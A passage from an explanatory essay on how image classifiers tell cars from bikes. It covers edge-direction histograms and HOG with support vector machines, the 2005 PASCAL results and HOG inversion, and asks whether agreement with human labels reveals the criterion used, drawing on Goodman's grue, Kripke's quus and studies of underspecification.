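# Telling cars from bikes and understanding what a car is

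## Pattern classifiers and the two questions they raise

A pattern classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels. A simple one labels street photographs "car" or "bike". Given a thousand new photographs, it may label nearly all of them correctly, about as reliably as a person would. It can do this by measuring which way the edges in each picture run, and it may hold no information about driving, passengers or roads.

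There are two disputes about programs like this. The first is whether such sorting counts as intelligence. The second is what the program's agreement with human answers proves, and in particular whether the program uses the same features of the picture as a person does. Both depend on how a classifier reaches its answer.

### Learning from labelled examples

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of brightness and colour values. The program uses these values to compute features, the quantities on which it bases its decision. A toy car-bike sorter might use two features, the object's width relative to its height and how much of the background shows through it, since a bicycle frame has large gaps and a car door doesn't. The label is the correct answer for a picture, here "car" or "bike".

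Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, an introductory chapter on the subject, defines a classifier as a function from lists of features to labels. With two features, every photograph becomes a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the simplest kind of classifier is a straight line across the sheet. Points on one side get the label "car" and points on the other side get "bike". As a formula, the toy sorter answers "car" whenever

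w₁ × (width ÷ height) + w₂ × (share of background showing through) + w₀ > 0

and "bike" otherwise. The three w's are fixed numbers, the weights, and they settle where the line runs.

A programmer can choose the weights by hand, using what she knows about vehicles. Loog illustrates this hand-made approach with apples and oranges. The programmer gathers the known facts about the appearance, cells and chemistry of each fruit, builds a model of each, and assigns a new piece of fruit to whichever model fits it better. Loog then replaces the fruit with "foos" and "bars", two classes about which the programmer knows nothing. She has no facts to build models from, but she can still use learning from examples. She collects labelled foos and bars and lets a procedure adjust the weights until the formula gives the right label for as many of them as it can.

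The learning procedure makes no use of what the words "car" and "bike" mean. If someone replaced them with "foo" and "bar" throughout the data, it would draw the line in the same place. Human knowledge of vehicles still gets in through the people who supplied the labels, and perhaps through the programmer who thought of measuring gaps. The choice between writing rules and learning from data is old. According to *Pattern theory*, a paper on the mathematics of perception, logical rules and statistics were the two rival ways of combining the clues in the sound when the US defence agency ARPA launched its speech recognition effort in 1970.

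The labelled examples that a procedure learns from make up the training set. Perhaps the easiest learning method to picture is the nearest-neighbour rule, which learns by simply storing the training set. For a new photograph, it computes the distance from the new features to every stored set of features and copies the label of the closest one. A variant takes a vote among the k closest. Although this method only stores numbers and compares distances, Loog cites the surprising result that, as the training set grows and k grows with it at a suitable rate, the vote approaches the best possible classifier for those features, the one that always picks the more probable label.

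That holds only for the features the sorter has. As Loog also stresses, no classifier can recover information that the measurements left out. If a car and a rubbish skip happen to give the same two numbers, the toy sorter cannot tell them apart. Its line also divides the whole sheet, so it labels a horse or an empty street as a car or a bike unless the programmer adds a way to answer "neither". Even sensible labels have unclear cases. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois raise the question of whether "apple" is correct for a plastic apple or an apple core, and a toy car or a burnt-out wreck would raise the same question here.

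Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones, which make an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy on the training set is of little use, since the nearest-neighbour rule will normally score 100% there because every stored picture is its own closest match. Developers therefore keep back a test set of labelled pictures that plays no part in the training. Loog calls grading a classifier on the examples that built it a major mistake that practitioners still make. He also gives a rough formula for the uncertainty of an error rate e measured on N test items, √(e(1 − e)/N). If a sorter gets 98% of 1,000 test photographs right, the uncertainty in that figure is about 0.44 of a percentage point, taking one standard deviation.

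It is solid only for pictures of a certain sort, though. The training distribution is the range of cases the training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. If a photographer took every picture by day in a flat Dutch city, the distribution contains many upright bicycles, hardly any snow, and no cars lying on their roofs. A classifier's true error rate is the probability that it mislabels a case drawn at random from a given distribution, and a test set gives an estimate of that rate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of how researchers score their models, gives three conditions for a sound estimate: the test items must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from that same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Google's glossary calls the assumption of independent draws from an unchanging distribution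 "the ideal gas of machine learning", useful in theory but almost never exactly true.

Even when all three conditions hold, the score supports a conclusion only about this population of pictures with these labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding "the program can recognise cars" requires further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. This caution is justified in practice because accuracy figures do not carry over from one collection of data to another, even a similar one, as Moritz Hardt points out in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The ranking of models from better to worse does tend to carry over, at least for image classifiers.

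### Answers and criteria

Two people can both call the same twenty-euro note genuine but use different criteria. A judge's criterion consists of the properties of a case that the judge's answer depends on. Suppose one person held the note up to the light and found the portrait watermark, which the Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* lists among the features to check. The other got the note from a bank clerk and trusts bank clerks. The first person's criterion is a property of the paper, while the second's is a property of the clerk.

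"Depends on" means that if the property changed, the answer would change with it. If the clerk passes on a forgery without a watermark, the careful person rejects it and the trusting one accepts it. If a stranger in a car park offers a genuine note, the careful person may well accept it while the trusting one refuses. They hardly ever disagree on ordinary days, because such cases are rare. The European Central Bank (2026), in *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025*, reported 14 detected counterfeits for every million genuine notes in circulation. If that count is close to the true one, somebody who called every note genuine would be right about 99.9986% of the time. An observer could follow the two people for years, see them agree every time, and learn almost nothing about how either of them judges.

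A cash machine can also judge the note. Banco de España's *How well do you know your euro banknotes?* mentions security features that cash machines can detect but people cannot see without special equipment. The machine accepts the same note as the other two judges, but it uses features that neither of them could have used. All three criteria are reasonable. Trusting the clerk takes no effort and nearly always works, and the machine's criterion is probably the best of the three, since the European Central Bank says that tested machines reliably catch counterfeits.

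The toy car-bike sorter uses a clear criterion, a weighted combination of proportions and gaps. The criterion a person uses to label the same photographs is less clear, even to that person. It could be the wheels, the overall outline, a rider on top, or all of these at once, and the labels do not record which. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish a task described in words ("tell cars from bikes") from the particular collection of pictures and labels that stands in for it. The collection determines which answers count as right, but many different criteria could produce those answers on those pictures.

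### Intelligence and agreement

The intelligence question is whether sorting by statistical regularities is a form of intelligence. Google's glossary defines artificial intelligence as a non-human program or model "that can solve sophisticated tasks", and one of its examples is a program that identifies diseases from radiologic images. That program is a classifier, so the car-bike sorter may also count as AI under this definition. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) argues that the statistics of language are not enough to produce understanding, though it allows that computers could achieve it by other means. The essay is about language, and understanding may be a stricter notion than intelligence, but someone who accepts its argument will probably doubt that the statistics of pictures are enough either. Much of this disagreement depends on how one defines intelligence.

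The criterion question is whether matching human answers shows that a system uses human criteria. The banknote example suggests that it does not always. It is still unclear how often the criteria differ in practice, for which systems, and how anyone could find out. The same difficulty arises when language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, grade written answers. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, point out that such graders may agree because they detect real quality or because they share the same blind spots, and that the rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish the two. This matters more when the judgement is about whether a news story is credible or an action is wrong. A program that judges news by its prose style could match human graders on everyday stories but fail on a well-written hoax.

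Answering one question does not settle the other. Nobody doubts the intelligence of a blind pedestrian who tells an approaching car from a bicycle by its sound, yet her criterion has nothing in common with that of a sighted person sorting photographs. An alien visitor who saw only heat might pick out cars by their warm engines, and also be able to drive one, repair it and explain why it exists. The visitor would be an intelligent judge with criteria entirely unlike ours. Conversely, a simple device that checks for the portrait watermark uses exactly the same criterion as the careful person, but few people would call it intelligent for that reason.

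The two questions are logically independent, but the same evidence can still bear on both. Many people would want an intelligent system to cope with unfamiliar situations, and the criterion a judge uses strongly affects how it handles them. Researchers can investigate that criterion empirically by changing one property of a picture at a time and checking whether the answer changes, but they can't use such experiments to determine what the word "intelligence" ought to mean.

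The toy sorter has only two features and three weights, and some of the reluctance to call it intelligent surely comes from how little that is compared with what any driver knows. In Britain, an examiner working from the government's *Car 'show me, tell me' vehicle safety questions* (2017) may ask a learner how to check the brakes (they should not feel spongy, and the car should not pull to one side), how high a head restraint must be to protect someone in a crash, or how to check that the tyres have the required 1.6 mm of tread. The learner should also know that a car needs far more room to stop at higher speeds, from 75 feet at 30 mph to 315 feet at 70 mph by the rule of thumb that the RAC, a British motoring organisation, gives for the theory test. The national driving standard also requires drivers to consider how starting the engine might affect a passing horse rider (*Role 2*) and to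 judge whether medicine, tiredness or their emotional state has made them unfit to drive (*Role 1*). Drivers also know things that examiners don't ask about, such as that people sit inside a car, that it needs fuel or charge, and that a small child should not play behind one. Much of this knowledge concerns what would happen if somebody did something, and some of it, like the feel of a failing brake, cannot be seen in a photograph.

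Not every system is as bare as the toy sorter. Four kinds matter for the two questions, and they differ in how much they learn and in what they can do besides sorting:

- In classifiers with hand-designed features, a programmer decides what to measure, edge directions for instance, and training sets only the weights.
- Trained image networks start from the pixels and learn the features as well, through many layers of weighted sums. No programmer picks their criterion, and reading the code will not reveal it.
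- Vision-language models learn from images together with text and can answer questions about a picture in words, including questions about what the object in it is for.
- Systems with world models have an internal representation from which they can predict how a situation will develop, including under their own actions, such as where a car will end up if it brakes now.

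## How a program tells cars from bikes by edge directions

A program has to find the vehicle in a picture before it can measure proportions and gaps as the toy sorter does. Edge directions are easier to get, because a program can look for edges at every pixel without knowing where the vehicle is. An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, such as the line where a dark roof meets a bright sky. From the side, a car has long, nearly horizontal edges along its roof, windows and sills. A bicycle has slanting frame tubes, and the edges of its spokes and tyres run in all directions. This difference alone may be enough to sort the photographs.

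### From brightness to a histogram

For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness of the neighbour above from that of the neighbour below:

Gx = I(x + 1, y) − I(x − 1, y)

Gy = I(x, y + 1) − I(x, y − 1)

I(x, y) is the brightness in column x and row y, counting rows from the top. PyImageSearch's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients and car logo recognition*, a programming tutorial, writes the same step as a small filter that slides over the image. The two differences together make up the gradient, which points to where the picture gets brighter fastest. It has a strength and an angle:

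strength = √(Gx² + Gy²)

angle = arctan(Gy ÷ Gx)

Suppose a pixel's neighbours have brightness 100 on the left, 160 on the right, 100 above and 180 below. Then Gx is 60, Gy is 80, the strength is 100 and the angle is about 53°. The edge runs at right angles to that direction, because brightness changes fastest across an edge and hardly at all along it.

The program then sets up a few bins, each for a range of directions, and adds each pixel's strength to the bin for its direction, a step programmers call voting. A pixel on a sharp roof line adds a lot, and a pixel in a smooth patch of sky adds almost nothing. The simplest version puts changes from light to dark in the same bin as changes from dark to light, so the bins only need to cover 180°. The totals form an edge-direction histogram.

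Finally, the program normalises the histogram by dividing each total by the sum of all the totals. If brighter sunlight doubles every brightness difference in the scene, the totals double too, but each total's share of the sum stays the same.

### A worked example

Take four bins, for horizontal edges, vertical edges and the two diagonals. All the shares in this example are invented. The sorter computes

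score = horizontal − first diagonal − second diagonal + 0.125

and answers "car" if the score is positive and "bike" if it is negative.

| Picture | Horizontal | Vertical | First diagonal | Second diagonal | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.275 | car |
| Bike | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.275 | bike |
| Calm sea | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.625 | car |
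| Same car, camera tilted 45° | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.425 | bike |

Like the formula in the previous section, this one compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The weights are 1 for horizontal edges, 0 for vertical ones and −1 for each diagonal. Without the constant, the car would score 0.15 and the bike −0.40. The border should lie halfway between these scores, at −0.125, so adding a constant of 0.125 moves it to zero.

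The sorter gets both vehicles right, but a picture of calm sea scores more than twice as high as the car. The waves make long horizontal lines, which count towards "car", and the formula doesn't limit how much they can count. The score measures how far a picture lies from the border between "car" and "bike", not how much it resembles a car. With the four shares as coordinates, the sea is almost as far from the car as the bike is (0.30 compared with 0.33). A programmer could therefore catch this error by adding a rule that answers "neither" for anything too far from the known examples.

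Such a rule would not help with the tilted car. Tilting the camera by 45° turns the horizontal edges into diagonal ones and the diagonal edges into horizontal and vertical ones. The tilted car is 0.17 from the bike and 0.45 from its upright photograph, so the nearest-neighbour rule would also classify it as a bike. A bike photographed with the same tilt scores 0.025, just enough to be classified as a car. The programmer could add tilted cars to the training set, but their shares would lie among those of ordinary bikes, so a line that put them on the car side would probably put some bikes there too.

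### How the program learns the weights

The weights in the example are arbitrary. In practice, a program learns them from labelled pictures, and for edge directions the usual method has been the linear support vector machine. Many lines may separate the training cars from the training bikes. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip on both sides, because a new car that differs slightly from the training cars should then still fall on the right side.

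Write x for a picture's list of shares, w for the list of weights and b for the constant, so that the score is w · x + b. Let y be 1 for a car and −1 for a bike. The procedure looks for the w and b that make the following as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C × (sum over all training pictures of max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b)))

The width of the strip is 2 ÷ ‖w‖, so small weights mean a wide strip. The second part is a penalty, which is zero for a picture outside the strip on the correct side and grows as a picture moves into the strip or over to the wrong side. The programmer chooses the number C, which sets how much a few awkward pictures can narrow the strip. Pictures far from the border on the correct side don't affect the result. The pictures that do are called support vectors, which give the method its name.

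With only the car and the bike from the table as training pictures, and a large enough C, the answer can be worked out by hand. The widest strip lies at right angles to the line joining the two points, and the score becomes

(5 × horizontal + vertical − 3 × first diagonal − 3 × second diagonal − 0.5) ÷ 1.1

The car now scores exactly 1 and the bike exactly −1. The sea scores about 2.3 and the tilted car about −1.5, so the program still makes both mistakes with properly learned weights.

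### HOG

A histogram of the whole image doesn't record where the edges are. Cutting a photograph of a car into square tiles and shuffling them would hardly change the share of edges in each direction, apart from the new edges at the seams. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, records roughly where the edges are by making a separate histogram for each small cell of the image and keeping the histograms in order.

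Dalal and Triggs (2005) made HOG popular with *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, which used it to find people in photographs. Their program works on a window of 64 by 128 pixels. It computes the gradients as above, without smoothing the picture first. In a colour picture, it uses the colour channel with the strongest gradient at each pixel. Each cell measures 8 by 8 pixels and has nine bins of 20°. A pixel splits its vote between the two nearest bins, so a tiny change of angle can't move the whole vote. The pixel from the earlier example, at 53°, would give about 84% of its vote to the bin centred on 50° and the rest to the one centred on 70°.

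The program groups the cells into two-by-two blocks and normalises each block separately, so a shadow over one half of a person does not hide the edges there. The blocks overlap by half, which gives 7 across and 15 down, or 105 in all. With four cells per block and nine bins per cell, the description has 105 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers. Most cells appear in it several times, each time normalised with different neighbours. The last step, as shown in the processing chain in Ramalingam, *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, is a linear support vector machine that classifies the description as "object" or "non-object".

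The learned weights now form a kind of template. A car template can have a large positive weight for horizontal edges near the top of the window, where the roof should be, and a negative weight for the same edges lower down. This should help with calm sea, because its horizontal lines appear everywhere and would gain points in some cells and lose them in others. It doesn't help much with the tilted camera, because tilting moves the edges into different bins and cells.

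### The 2005 PASCAL challenge

In early 2005 a European research network called PASCAL ran a competition for programs that recognize cars, bicycles, motorbikes and people in photographs. *Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge Results* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2005) describes its two tasks. In classification, a program had to decide whether a photograph contained at least one object of a given class, such as a car. In detection, it also had to draw a box around each one, and a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Neither task was quite the forced choice between "car" and "bike" in the worked example, since one street scene can contain both.

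*The 2005 PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Zisserman and colleagues, describes a contest in which twelve teams took part. The organisers supplied 684 training photographs, 272 with cars and 114 with bicycles, and two test sets. The easier test set came from the same pool as the training photographs. The organisers collected the harder one from Google Images, and its objects varied more in size, viewpoint and how much of them was hidden. The main classification score was the accuracy at the threshold where the rates of misses and false alarms are equal, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best scores were 0.961 for cars and 0.930 for bicycles on the easier set, and 0.720 for cars and 0.728 for bicycles on the harder one.

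The best classifiers described small patches of each photograph with SIFT rather than HOG. SIFT is older but also makes histograms of gradient directions. The classifiers then assigned each patch to one of a fixed list of types and counted how often each type occurred. These counts reflect how edges are arranged within patches, but not where the patches were in the photograph. This method scored 0.961 for cars, which suggests that a program can recognize cars well without any overall picture of a car's shape, at least in photographs like those it learned from.

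Everingham and colleagues suggest that some of the success may have come from unintended regularities in the backgrounds rather than from the vehicles. One team's program did worse when the team used the outlines of the objects to leave out the background during training.

Dalal and Triggs entered their HOG program for detection. For cars they used a wider window, 112 by 56 pixels, and 18 direction bins over the full 360°, so that dark-to-light edges counted separately from light-to-dark ones. Separating them helped with cars and motorbikes, which have dark tyres on light rims, but hurt detection of people, whose clothes can be lighter or darker than the background. Detection was scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the objects with few false alarms. The HOG program came first for cars on both test sets, with 0.613 on the easier one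 and 0.304 on the harder. The only entries for bicycles were one team's deliberately simple baselines. Everingham and colleagues remark that "wiry" objects like bicycles had only recently begun to attract attention.

The same program scored 0.013 for people on the easier set, which is close to useless. The training set had only 84 photographs with people in them. When Dalal and Triggs used their own training set instead, the score rose to 0.410. More data can therefore help this method enormously when there is very little, but it may not keep helping as the training set grows.

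### The car in the sea

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows a photograph in which a HOG detector gave a high car score to a patch of sea water, much like the invented calm sea in the worked example. A person looking at the patch sees only water. The detector was a deformable part model, one of the best detectors available at the time. It combines a template for the whole object with smaller templates for its parts and lets the parts shift a little.

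To find out what had gone wrong, they tried to turn the HOG description back into a picture. This is harder than it sounds, because no formula undoes the calculation. They took a very large number of small image patches along with the HOG description of each, and had a program learn two matching sets of building blocks, U for pictures and V for descriptions. The sets match in the sense that if a certain mixture of the blocks in V gives a patch's description, the same mixture of the blocks in U gives approximately the patch itself. To invert a description φ, the program looks for the mixture α that makes

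‖Vα − φ‖² + λ‖α‖₁

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the mixture fits the description, and the second favours mixtures of only a few blocks. The rebuilt picture is then Uα. When they did this for the patch of sea, the result looked like a car.

They did the same with some of the detector's most confident false alarms for people, chairs and cars, and every rebuilt picture looked like the object the detector had reported. The originals included a bus that the detector had marked as a chair and cherries it had marked as a person.

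The building blocks come from ordinary photographs, so the rebuilt picture contains things that usually go with such edges, whether or not they were in the description. For example, a version that works in colour often paints grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not store colour. The blocks could also have supplied parts of the car, but probably not the whole car. According to an earlier version of the paper, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, the blocks cover only five by five cells, and the program builds larger pictures by averaging overlapping pieces. A small block could supply a wheel-like curve, but the arrangement of the pieces into a car must come mostly from the description.

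The rebuilt pictures also carry some information about the originals, though not much. Vondrick and colleagues showed people rebuilt pictures of objects from twenty classes and asked them to name the class. People were right 58.5% of the time for cars and 30.7% for bicycles, where guessing would give 5%. They did better on bicycles (40.5%) when HOG was drawn the traditional way, as small star-shaped diagrams of the edge directions in each cell, probably because the circles of the wheels stand out there.

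#### Why different pictures share a description

HOG is designed to discard much of the information in an image. It counts the edges in a cell without recording where in the cell they are, so a line can move by a few pixels with nearly no change to the description. It also drops colour, and normalisation removes most of the difference between strong and weak contrast. The project page of *HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) shows a photograph of a man in a dark room. The background looks black, but the picture rebuilt from HOG shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair, because normalisation has amplified the faint edges behind him.

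Counting also shows that many pictures must share each description, or come very close to sharing it. A window of 64 by 128 pixels has 8,192 brightness values, but its histograms hold only 1,152 totals, nine for each of 128 cells, before the overlapping blocks repeat them. In general, nobody can recover 8,192 independent numbers from 1,152. Most of the pictures that share a description would look like noise, but some look like ordinary photographs. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered pictures until each had the HOG description of a quite different picture while still looking like itself. This worked when the patches hardly overlapped, and less well as the overlap grew, so exact matches are probably rare with the overlapping blocks that Dalal and Triggs used.

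A classifier can mistake a patch of sea for a car even if their descriptions don't match exactly. If they did match, no classifier could tell the two apart, just as the toy sorter could not tell a car from a skip. If the descriptions are merely close, a linear classifier's scores for them differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the descriptions, so it can separate them only with large weights. Training a support vector machine penalizes large weights because they also magnify every accidental difference between cars.

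#### Would more data or a better algorithm help?

For this reason, Vondrick and colleagues concluded that bigger datasets or a better learning algorithm were unlikely to remove such false alarms. In the 2012 version, they wrote that "the features are to blame". They also tested this by replacing the learning algorithm with people. Participants saw rebuilt HOG pictures of patches that the detector had picked out, about a fifth of which were correct, and judged whether each one showed the object. Each patch was judged by 25 people, and their combined answers were only as good as the detector's for cars and slightly better for chairs. For cats, there seemed to be the most room for improvement. When participants saw the original photographs of the chair patches, their judgments were almost perfect.

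The gap between the two chair results is good evidence that converting a photograph to a HOG picture loses something important. The tie on cars is weaker evidence that the detector had reached the limit of HOG, because people have a lifetime of practice with ordinary pictures and none with HOG pictures. The inversion also loses some fine detail that a much slower method, running for days, recovered. A program could conceivably find a pattern in the 3,780 numbers that no person would notice in the rebuilt picture.

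Studies of larger training sets support part of the conclusion. For eleven classes, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, collected about ten times as many examples as the standard PASCAL set, including 7,401 bicycles instead of 614. Cars were not among the eleven because the standard set already had more of them. Detectors made of several fixed HOG templates stopped improving at around ten templates and a hundred examples per template. Some standard programs got worse with more data until the researchers readjusted a setting much like the C above.

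But the same study found that models built from parts did significantly better on the same features, and it concluded explicitly that the feature space was not what limited the simpler templates. I think this is compatible with "the features are to blame", although the two seem to contradict each other, because they concern different errors. Vondrick is an author of both papers.

Using parts helps a detector miss fewer real objects, because it can detect ones that match none of its fixed templates. The car in the sea is a false alarm, and the detector that produced it already used parts.

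In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) assembled a car training set of 25,774 examples. Their two HOG-based detectors kept improving as the set grew only if the number of templates also grew, which made the detectors much slower. By then, other researchers were replacing hand-designed features with learned ones. The mean average precision of *Fast R-CNN* (2015), a neural network detector, rose from 66.9% to 70.0% when its training set roughly tripled.

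### What the numbers contain

The four shares in the worked example contain almost no information about cars. They show that a picture has many horizontal edges, as do pictures of the sea, a bookshelf or a set of blinds. The 3,780 numbers of a HOG description contain much more information, since they give the rough outline of whatever is in the window. The learned weights contain some information about cars in general, namely which edges tend to occur where. When Vondrick and colleagues turned the weights of several detectors into pictures, the class was often recognisable from the picture alone.

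All of this information is about how cars look in photographs. The description and the weights do not include a car's size in metres, or the fact that it is hollow and has seats inside. They also do not connect the round shapes at the bottom with rolling, or the vehicle with a driver, fuel or a road. Removing the engines from cars would not change the program's answers or make them wrong.

The method worked because cars have a regular appearance. They stand on their wheels, and most photographers hold the camera level, so roofs and sills look roughly horizontal. Most cars in the first PASCAL set appear from the side or the front. Local normalisation removes much of the variation in light, and the cells absorb small differences between car models. The calculation is also fast, which matters when a program has to score a window at every position and size in a photograph. Zhu and colleagues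 describe HOG templates with linear support vector machines as the dominant approach to object detection for several years. A few hundred labelled examples were often enough to train a template.

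## Why agreeing with human answers leaves the criterion open

Suppose an edge-direction sorter and a person give the same answers to 1,000 test photographs, and another 20 photographs haven't been tested. With two possible labels, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to label those 20. Each of them, combined with the 1,000 answers, makes a rule that fits all the evidence so far. Nearly all of these rules are implausible. But one may use edge directions and another whatever the person looks for, and if the 20 include a car photographed with a tilted camera, these two rules may well label it differently.

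Checking more photographs does not settle which rule is behind the answers, because rules that agree on all of them could still disagree on photographs nobody has taken yet. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses is true. Saying that sensible people ignore silly rules does not settle it either, because it is hard to say what makes a rule silly.

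### Grue and quus

Suppose every emerald examined before some future time t is green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after t. Rudolf Carnap replied that "grue" is unsuitable for predictions because its definition mentions a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word that mentions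 a time. Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more predictions, which he called entrenchment. This describes how people choose between the hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that the next emerald will be green.

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke poses a puzzle about meaning. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she ought to answer 5. Her earlier answers fit both functions. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. One reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), this reply has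 at least two difficulties. Some numbers are too large for any human brain, so her dispositions do not rule out a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. The reply also implies that someone disposed to forget to carry means a different function by "plus", rather than making mistakes in addition. In his own "sceptical solution", Kripke gives up the search for such a fact and appeals to the community, which says that she means addition if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough. Other philosophers hold that meaning plus is a fact of its own kind, which nobody can explain in simpler terms.

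David Lewis answered both puzzles by arguing that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones, and the same goes for grue. The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties of things and mathematical functions.

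Kripke's puzzle is less of a problem for a classifier than for a speaker, because a classifier's code and weights determine its output for any picture of the right size, and therefore its criterion. Anyone who has the program can test it on a tilted car. The remaining difficulty is closer to Goodman's, since nobody can test every picture and someone has to decide which untested ones matter.

### How far two rules can part

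If one knows how the new cases differ from the old ones, there is a simple limit on the disagreement. Let e be the share of training cases on which two rules disagree, and suppose that no case is more than B times as frequent in the new setting as it was in training. The disputed cases can then be at most B times as frequent too, so

disagreement in the new setting ≤ B × e

With e = 1% and B = 10, the limit is 10%. For example, suppose a sorter and a person disagree on exactly the pictures taken with a strongly tilted camera, which make up 1% of the training photographs. If such pictures make up 10% of the new photographs, the rate of disagreement rises to 10%, which is the worst case. If none of the new photographs are tilted, the sorter and the person will always agree.

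When the new setting contains cases that the old one lacked, no value of B is large enough, so B sets no limit on how often two rules can disagree there. The photographs from the flat Dutch city included no cars lying on their roofs. Two rules could agree on all of them and still disagree on nearly everything in an insurer's archive of road accidents.

In practice, e has to be estimated from a test. If two rules disagree at a rate of e, the chance that they agree on all 1,000 randomly drawn photographs is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once e is above about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no disagreement can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. If the rules agreed on all of 100,000 photographs, the limit would be about 0.003%.

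Both figures hold only for the distribution that the test photographs came from. For any other distribution, the tester has to multiply them by B, and after 1,000 tests the limit passes 100% when B reaches about 334. Ratios this large are plausible: if overturned cars appear in one street photograph in a thousand and in half of the accident archive, they are 500 times as frequent in the archive.

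### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that real training methods often produce rules that match on the test but differ elsewhere. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution.

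Their simplest example is a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case numbers determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 8% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to tell the two cases apart, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

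For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. They stress-tested both groups on ImageNet pictures that had been degraded, for example by pixelation, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and arrangements. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

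| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated ImageNet | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Two copies disagree, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures also barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. How these copies classify pictures depends partly on the seed, in a way the standard test does not detect.

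Two models that are each right 76% of the time can be wrong about different pictures, so equal accuracy does not imply agreement even on the standard test. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 copies were wrong roughly three-quarters of the time, and with so many labels to choose from, two wrong answers will often differ. So disagreement on half of the answers is weaker evidence of different criteria than it seems. The BiT copies disagreed much less, which suggests that more training data and a larger model do narrow the range of rules, though not to a single rule.

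The same thing happened in medicine. Ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease did about equally well on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but varied more on a fifth type that was missing from it. In one comparison, two copies' stated probabilities matched the true rates almost equally well on the four familiar types, but one copy's matched clearly better on the fifth.

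Perhaps the clearest case comes from BERT, a language model from 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of it to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. But when a sentence mentioned a profession, some versions relied much more than others on how many women work in it, with correlations with US employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Choosing between these versions by accuracy would therefore leave the degree of gender stereotyping more or less to chance.

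*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) gives a way to estimate how far the data are from determining a single solution. The method is to train as many models as possible that fit the data equally well, while forcing them to differ from one another, and count how many succeed.

### The same picture from different networks

In all these cases, the rules give different answers for some input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same answer for every input.

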